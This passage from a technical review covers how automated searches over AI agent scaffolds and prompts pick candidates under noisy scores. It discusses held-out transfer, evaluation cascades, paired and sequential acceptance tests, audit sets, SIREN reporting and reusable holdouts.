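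Wang and colleagues suggest that revision helps in games because they are hard, unfamiliar and give constant feedback, whereas a command line is enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. The room for improvement also depends on the model. They note that VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5 when only the notes are revised.

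### Searches that did help on new tasks

The best evidence that gains carry over to new tasks comes from small models that often fail to finish. Tian and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 48 travel-planning tasks and tested them on 72 others, with four runs in most cases. On the held-out tasks, Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 out of 1, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 0.32 to 0.44. Those gains are several times larger than the measurement noise. On 117 web tasks that the search had not used, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 0.26 to 0.34.

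They explain the gains by sorting failed runs into two groups. In the first, the agent gets stuck repeating a call or runs out of steps, and in the second, it delivers a bad plan. The search mostly fixed the first kind of failure. With the evolved scaffold, the smaller model delivered a plan on 90% of the held-out tasks, up from 55%. The share of runs that ended in a bad plan did not fall for either model.

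This pattern makes it important to compare the evolved scaffold with repeated attempts on an equal budget, which Tian and colleagues acknowledge they did not do. A very simple version, rerunning the original agent up to three times until it delivers a plan, might have come close to the evolved scaffold. A program can check whether a plan was delivered without judging its quality. If attempts were independent, rerunning would raise delivery from 55% to 91%, at an average of 1.65 attempts per task. With plans of the same quality as before, the score would be about 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the evolved scaffold. The real score would be lower, because an agent that gets stuck on a task once will probably get stuck there again. But rerunning would avoid the search, which used about 5,000 attempts to test its 26 candidates for this model.

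The starting model also has to be good enough. In nine searches across eight models, Tian and colleagues found no gain for three small models whose delivered plans scored only 0.13 to 0.17. One of them delivered more plans after the search, but the plans were too poor to raise the score. A model that already delivered nearly all its plans, but wrote mostly poor ones, showed no clear gain either. Training the weights may suit such a model better. Qwen3.5-9B got about the same held-out score when it was fine-tuned on successful runs and used the original scaffold as when it used the evolved scaffold without fine-tuning.

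Strong agents raise a different difficulty, which Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express in a formula. Let $p_0$ be the share of tasks that the original scaffold solves, $r$ the share of its failures that the new scaffold fixes, and $q$ the share of its successes that the new one spoils. The change in the score is

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q,$$

which is positive only if

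$$q < \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\,r.$$

Suppose a new scaffold solves 20% of the tasks the original fails. If the original solves half of all tasks, the new one can fail up to 20% of those before its score drops below the original's. If the original solves 90% of all tasks, the new one can fail only 2.2% of those. An edit that helps a weak agent can therefore harm a strong one, even if it fixes the same share of failures.

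Xia and colleagues tested several searches in this situation. They had each search learn from the same runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 100 software tasks, then tested it on DeepSWE, a different benchmark with 113 tasks. One search was *Meta-Harness* (2026), which edits a scaffold's code after reading earlier versions and records of their runs. *Meta-Harness* had reported good transfer in text classification, where its scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine unfamiliar datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best earlier method. The table averages three runs, and the last two columns give the points won and lost on individual tasks.

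| Scaffold | Score on DeepSWE | Points won | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2 | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0 | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| TransHarness | 76.4 | 13.0 | 9.7 |

All three fixed about as much, but some broke more than others. Some of the fixes and breakages are luck. TransHarness is designed to limit the damage by intervening rarely. It compares a successful and a failed run of the same task, finds where they diverged, and writes a reminder that appears only when the agent reaches a similar point. A gain of 3.2 points over three runs could be chance, and Xia and colleagues were testing their own method against competitors. But TransHarness also raised the score in all twelve combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark that they tried, by 1.1 to 7.9 points, which would rarely happen by chance.

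Its success depended on how many tasks it learned from. The DeepSWE score fell by 3.2 points with 25 source tasks and by 2.4 with 50, but rose by 1.2 with 75 and by 3.2 with all 100. Wang and colleagues' search learned from only 45 tasks, which may be one reason it gained nothing on new ones.

Other developers have also begun to separate search tasks from test tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did for DarwinX on TerminalWorld. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searches on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tests on the other 450. A score on 450 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of tasks, compared with about 8 for Wang and colleagues' 34. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of search tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so that an edit has to work for all five at once, and adds five more benchmarks for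 testing.

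## Ways to select reliably under noise

A search uses noisy scores to pick the best of several candidates, to decide whether that candidate should replace the incumbent, and to report how much the result has improved. A method that reduces errors in one of these steps may not help with the others. For example, testing the final scaffold on new tasks corrects the reported gain, but it doesn't recover a better candidate that the search has already rejected.

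### Spending the budget in stages

Most candidates in a pool have little chance of being the best, so testing them all equally wastes evaluations. An evaluation cascade tests every candidate on a few questions and uses the remaining evaluations on those that did well.

Suppose a developer can run 5,000 evaluations on the 50 scaffolds from the earlier example, whose true accuracies vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 3 points. She can test every scaffold on 100 questions, or she can test every scaffold on 50, keep the top ten, and test those on 250 new questions each. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors, and the score in its second row uses only the new questions.

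| Plan | Winner's score | Winner's true accuracy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions for each of 50 | 42.3% | 33.7% | 8.6 points |
| 50 questions for each of 50, then 250 for each of 10 | 37.9% | 34.7% | 3.2 points |

The cascade finds a scaffold that is 1 point better, and the winner's measured score is much closer to its true score. It doesn't reliably find the best scaffold, which fails the first cut a little under half the time. The advantage comes from choosing more carefully among the ten that remain.

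Successive halving divides the budget equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one. With 50 candidates and 5,000 evaluations, there are six rounds of about 833 evaluations. Each candidate gets about 17 questions in the first round, and the two remaining candidates get about 417 each in the last. The early scores are noisy, but a candidate only has to score in the better half to survive those rounds.

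Statisticians call the general problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts. Only the final choice counts, so the player can use every pull to tell the leading machines apart, whereas a gambler also wants to win money along the way. TRIPLE, a 2024 method for choosing prompts, treats each prompt as an arm and each scored question as a pull.

Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade for scaffold search, in which only the best scaffolds from a first test get a larger one, because accurate scores take many attempts. They estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's score to half a point on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 would take more than 60 attempts per question, over 20 times the usual number. Retesting only the top 20% of scaffolds takes about half as much evaluation as giving all of them the larger test.

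They also replace the average score with the probability of dominance. Each scaffold is run several times, and its probability of dominance is the chance that one of its runs, chosen at random, beats a randomly chosen run from every other scaffold, with ties shared. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but the first wins 90% of comparisons.

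Which scaffold is better depends on what the developer needs. If she wants as many correct answers as possible over many runs, she should take the second. With many candidates, the measure can also rank an erratic scaffold first even though it is worse on average. Suppose ten scaffolds average 20% with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and an eleventh averages 19% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The eleventh has about a 31% chance of scoring highest, and each of the others has about a 7% chance.

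Random sampling with both the cascade and the probability of dominance found the scaffold that did about as well as a ten-way majority vote on AIME. That scaffold beat all those the searches had chosen with ordinary scoring. The experiment doesn't show how much each of the two changes contributed, and the extra testing in the cascade may explain most of the improvement.

### Cheap scores during the search, careful ones at the end

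A cascade needs a finished pool, but an evolutionary search also needs scores while it runs, to choose parents. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, studied how accurate those earlier scores have to be. They ran two evolutionary searches, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks with 300 search tasks each. Candidates stayed fairly weak without score feedback, but scoring on random subsets of the tasks produced candidates nearly as good as full scoring did.

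Luo and colleagues then replayed 24 fully scored searches, giving the program all 300 results for the first ten candidates but only 60 for each later one. They measured how often it correctly ordered two candidates whose full scores differed by at most 3 points. The last column gives the average difference in score between the ten candidates it ranked highest and the ten that were best on the full set.

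| The 60 tasks for each later candidate | How the program scores it | Close pairs in the right order | Loss in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same informative tasks | Estimate for all 300 tasks | 73.2% | 0.43 points |
| The same informative tasks | Plain average | 69.8% | 1.02 points |
| Different informative tasks | Estimate for all 300 tasks | 67.4% | 0.56 points |
| The same random tasks | Estimate for all 300 tasks | 64.9% | 0.71 points |
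| Different random tasks | Estimate for all 300 tasks | 62.6% | 0.78 points |

A task is informative for comparing candidates only if some solve it and others fail it. Testing candidates on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because related candidates tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose two scaffolds each solve 30% of tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.7. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points if they are tested on separate sets of 60 tasks, and 4.6 points if they are tested on the same 60.

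The plain average loses more in the top ten because it compares scores from different sets of tasks. The first ten candidates are scored on all the tasks, while later ones are scored on a subset that may be harder or easier. Luo and colleagues fit a statistical model to the first ten candidates' results and use it to estimate what each later candidate would score on the full set.

The EvalAlloc method combines these findings. It scores the first candidates on every task, scores later ones on 60 tasks that are mostly the same for all of them, and runs successive halving after the search. With ten fully scored candidates out of 80, the search stage takes 7,200 evaluations instead of 24,000. The final stage reuses the earlier results and runs only the missing evaluations.

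Over three searches per setting, EvalAlloc's final scaffolds scored higher on average than those from full evaluation in most settings, with about half as many evaluations in total. Small leads over three searches could be luck, but equal scores with half the evaluations would still be useful. However, the final stage reuses the same 300 tasks, so it can't remove luck in the choice of tasks.

### Comparing a candidate with the incumbent

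After finding a leading candidate, the program must decide whether to accept it. Greedy search compares only the two candidates' total scores, while a paired test compares their results on each question.

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 30. The candidate alone is right on 10, and the incumbent alone is right on 5. Greedy search accepts the candidate because it is ahead by 5 points. But only the 15 questions on which they differ are evidence about which is better. If the two were equally good, the candidate would win at least 10 of those 15 about 15% of the time. A search that required significance at the usual 5% level under McNemar's test, which makes this calculation, would reject the candidate.

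An ordinary test like this fixes the number of questions in advance. If the program checks the result after every question and stops as soon as it looks significant, it gets more chances to be fooled. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that allows such checking. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate at each question where the two differ. Its wealth $E$ changes by

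$$E \leftarrow E\,(1 + \lambda(2w - 1)),$$

where $w$ is 1 if the candidate was right and 0 if the incumbent was. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The program accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so no stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above 1. If the wealth had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, stopping there would give an expected wealth above 1. The chance of ever accepting such a candidate is therefore at most 5%, however often the program checks.

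The test is strict. Eight straight wins raise the wealth to 25.6, but seven raise it only to 17.1, and ten wins with five losses leave it at 1.8. One win and one loss together cut the wealth by a quarter, so a candidate has to win about 63% of the questions where it differs from the incumbent just to keep its typical wealth from shrinking. A candidate that differs on 20% of questions and wins 60% of those is 4 points better than the incumbent, yet PACE would reject it more than half the time even with unlimited questions. A bet that adapts to the results so far would have a better chance of detecting small improvements.

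Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, using 40 questions to select changes and 120 others to check each accepted change. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so the search had one large improvement to find. On GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, greedy search accepted an average of 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of them brought no gain on the check questions. PACE accepted only the correct change in each run. Both methods gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy search gained 54, but greedy search's results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

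An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE in this experiment. The large planted improvement was easy for either test to detect. PACE's contribution was early stopping, which used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy search. When the planted instruction did less damage, greedy search gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

In another experiment, the prompt had no large flaw to fix and the model sampled its answers at random. Greedy search accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, but 72% to 100% of them brought no gain, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes and stayed at the starting accuracy.

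The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept up to five of them on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* describes a related design, in which each change to an agent must pass such a test against a fixed error budget. But dividing a budget makes each test harder to pass. If 100 candidates shared a total risk of 5% equally, each candidate's wealth would have to reach 2,000, which takes 19 wins in a row. Shawn tried correcting for many tests over a run and found that the correction sometimes missed the real improvement.

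### Confirmation, thresholds and limits on losses

Select-then-confirm divides the selection set in two. The program picks the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other. The luck that helped the candidate win on the first half doesn't carry over to the second. But each half has fewer questions, so both steps are noisier, and a candidate that is no better than the incumbent still passes the confirmation nearly half the time.

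A Bayes threshold uses what is known about typical rewrites. If the real gains of rewrites have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and each measured gain has an independent error with standard deviation $e$, the best rule for a single decision is to accept the top candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

Suppose rewrites make the prompt 5 points worse on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measured gain has a standard error of 5 points. The threshold for accepting a rewrite is then a measured gain of 13.9 points. With four times as many questions, the threshold falls to 3.5 points. If rewrites neither help nor harm on average, the threshold is zero, and greedy acceptance is the best rule.

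The program uses $\mu$ and $s$ to set the threshold. Hu and Tang took them from an earlier pilot search on the same task, where they had scored every rewrite on a large set. They used separate values for the first round, since a single threshold would have been wrong for either the first rewrites or the later ones. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC, first rewrites had improved the prompt by 5.6 points on average, and later ones had made it 9.4 points worse.

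DarwinX's rule requires a net gain and limits the total loss across tasks. Zhang, Dai and colleagues made this first test permissive so that promising edits could reach the stricter later tests.

Noise makes the tolerance hard to set. Suppose an edit does nothing, and parent and child each have a 50% chance of solving any of 20 tasks on each of three attempts. The child will do worse on some tasks by chance, and those losses will total about 3.1 tasks on average. A tolerance below that would reject many harmless edits. The useless edit also has a 46% chance of showing a positive net gain. Requiring a positive net gain in a second, independent comparison as well would lower that chance to 21%.

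### Better decisions, but not better searches

Hu and Tang first tested acceptance rules on isolated decisions, drawing new questions each time. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayes threshold did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance where they could compare the two, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. The rewrites it accepted were harmful about as often as those accepted under the greedy rule.

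They then used the rules in full 20-round searches. The table gives the average held-out gain in points with 16 selection questions. The last two rows count the changes accepted across all 32 searches run with each rule.

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
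| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| Changes accepted | 69 | 3 | 31 | 50 |
| Of these, harmful | 19 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

None of the rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. On average, the Bayes threshold ended 2.1 points behind it, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind, which could easily be chance.

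McNemar's test is the clearest example of a rule that can avoid every harmful change and still produce a worse prompt. With 16 questions, a candidate needs at least five wins and no losses to pass at the 5% level, which is a measured gain of 31 points. Many useful rewrites on TREC improved the prompt by far less, so the test rejected almost all of them and the searches stayed close to their starting prompts. The greedy searches accepted a few harmful changes, but this hurt them less than missing those improvements would have.

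The Bayes threshold failed for other reasons. Its values for GSM8K came from a single pilot search, and on that task it accepted nine harmful changes out of 15. Even with the right values, the formula maximizes only the gain from the next decision and doesn't account for how accepting a rewrite changes the prompts the model writes afterwards.

Reusing the selection questions may also make greedy acceptance more cautious than isolated decisions suggest, because an incumbent that scored well on those questions by luck is harder to beat. To remove this lock-in effect, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set every round in a small test on TREC with 64 questions. The greedy search then accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and it gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This result is consistent with lock-in, but three exploratory runs can't establish the cause. If the incumbent's luck already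 blocks most harmful rewrites, a stricter acceptance rule adds little.

These results are compatible with PACE's. Shawn's first experiment had one improvement so large that even a strict test would detect it, while TREC had several smaller ones. A strict rule prevents pointless changes where rewrites seldom help, as on Banking77, but the greedy searches in Hu and Tang's main study lost little there.

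In exploratory experiments, Hu and Tang ran whole searches with a test similar to PACE that used an adaptive bet, three times per setting. They did not run whole searches with the published version. On TREC with 16 questions, the adaptive test accepted no changes, while greedy search gained 15.8 points. With 64 questions, the adaptive test gained 16.0 points from three accepted changes, while greedy search gained 17.8 points from 13. Its final selection score was 0.3 points too high, compared with 7.4 for greedy search. A developer who has to review every change might prefer having fewer of them despite the slightly smaller gain.

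### Checking the gain on an audit set

Correcting the reported gain is easier than correcting the search. The developer scores only the starting prompt and the final one on a small held-out set, called an audit set, and reports the difference.

Hu and Tang compared this with two methods that use only the search's own records, across 151 searches with 16 selection questions. They treated the gain on 300 other held-out questions as the true gain. The typical error is the root mean square error, which includes both bias and scatter.

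| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Selection score, shrunk to allow for luck | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit on 16 questions | 32 | 0 | 10.7 points |
| Audit on 64 questions | 128 | 0 | 5.7 points |
| Audit on 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

The 64-question audit adds a tenth to the 1,280 evaluations such a search runs on its candidates. It removes the bias, but its typical error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would require a few hundred audit questions.

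The shrinkage estimate pulls each accepted gain toward the average of its round, based on how much of the variation seems real. It works on average, but for individual combinations of model and task, its estimates ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. It can't correct for luck shared by all the candidates in a round.

A small audit can be less accurate than the selection score. In searches with 256 selection questions, the selection score was only 1.8 points too high on average, and its typical error was 4.7 points. The 64-question audit had no bias in those searches, but its typical error was 6.7 points.

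An audit set stays unbiased only if the developer does not act on its result. If she sees a poor result, runs another search and keeps the prompt with the better audit score, she has used the audit set for selection.

### Reporting the procedure with SIREN

An audit measures one final prompt. A company comparing two models may instead want to know how well each would do after tuning, including the risk of choosing the wrong prompt. SIREN, the reporting method that Xu, Zhang and colleagues propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, estimates this from a separate pool of questions after the search has finished. It works as follows:

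1. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. The program randomly divides the question pool into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. It scores every candidate on the scoring part and converts the scores into weights.
4. It scores the candidates on the held-out part and takes the weighted average.
5. It repeats this with other divisions and averages the results.

Within each split, no question is used for both weighting and measurement, so a candidate's luck on the weighting questions can't inflate its held-out score. The program also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for noise in both parts.

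If candidate $k$ scores $s_k$ on the scoring part, as a number from 0 to 1, its weight is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

A small $\tau$ gives nearly all the weight to the top candidate, and a large one spreads it more evenly. The main experiments use $\tau = 1$, which spreads it widely. Three prompts that score 60%, 70% and 80% get weights of 30%, 33% and 37%. If those scores are also the true accuracies, SIREN's estimate is about 70.7%, while a developer who deploys the best prompt would get 80%.

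In tests on MMLU-Pro, Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that the winner's own score could be too optimistic, while SIREN's estimate stayed close to its target. That target is the expected result of SIREN's rule, which picks a prompt at random according to the weights, so a small bias doesn't mean that SIREN accurately predicts how well the top prompt will do. The developer would need a smaller $\tau$ for that, and the proofs don't automatically cover always picking the highest score because they require a smooth rule.

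The guarantees also apply only to the shortlist from one finished search. They don't cover how much the result would vary if the developer reran the whole search.

### Reusing a held-out set

A developer who checks her progress repeatedly will run out of audit questions. Two methods from 2015 allow more checks by limiting what each check reveals.

Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout, in which the search can access the held-out questions only through a program. For each candidate, the program compares the candidate's scores on the training and held-out sets. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The program stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores.

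Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards in machine-learning competitions. It reports a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a best score of 60% and a margin of 3 points, entries that score 55% and 62% are both reported as 60%, so a competitor can't use small differences to work out which changes happened to suit the test questions.

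Both methods assume that the held-out questions are a random sample of the tasks that matter, and that information about them reaches the search only through the permitted answers. The reusable holdout also assumes that the search rarely overfits the training set, since each detected case uses up some of its budget. The Ladder keeps only the best score so far accurate and gives no useful information about weaker candidates.

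These conditions conflict with the way many optimizers work. GEPA chooses parents by their results on individual selection tasks, and DarwinX reads records of runs on the tasks it uses for scoring. Either could keep a protected held-out set for occasional checks, but protecting the selection set would remove the feedback that guides the search. With only a few dozen questions, the added noise or the margin would also hide most of the improvements a developer hopes to detect.
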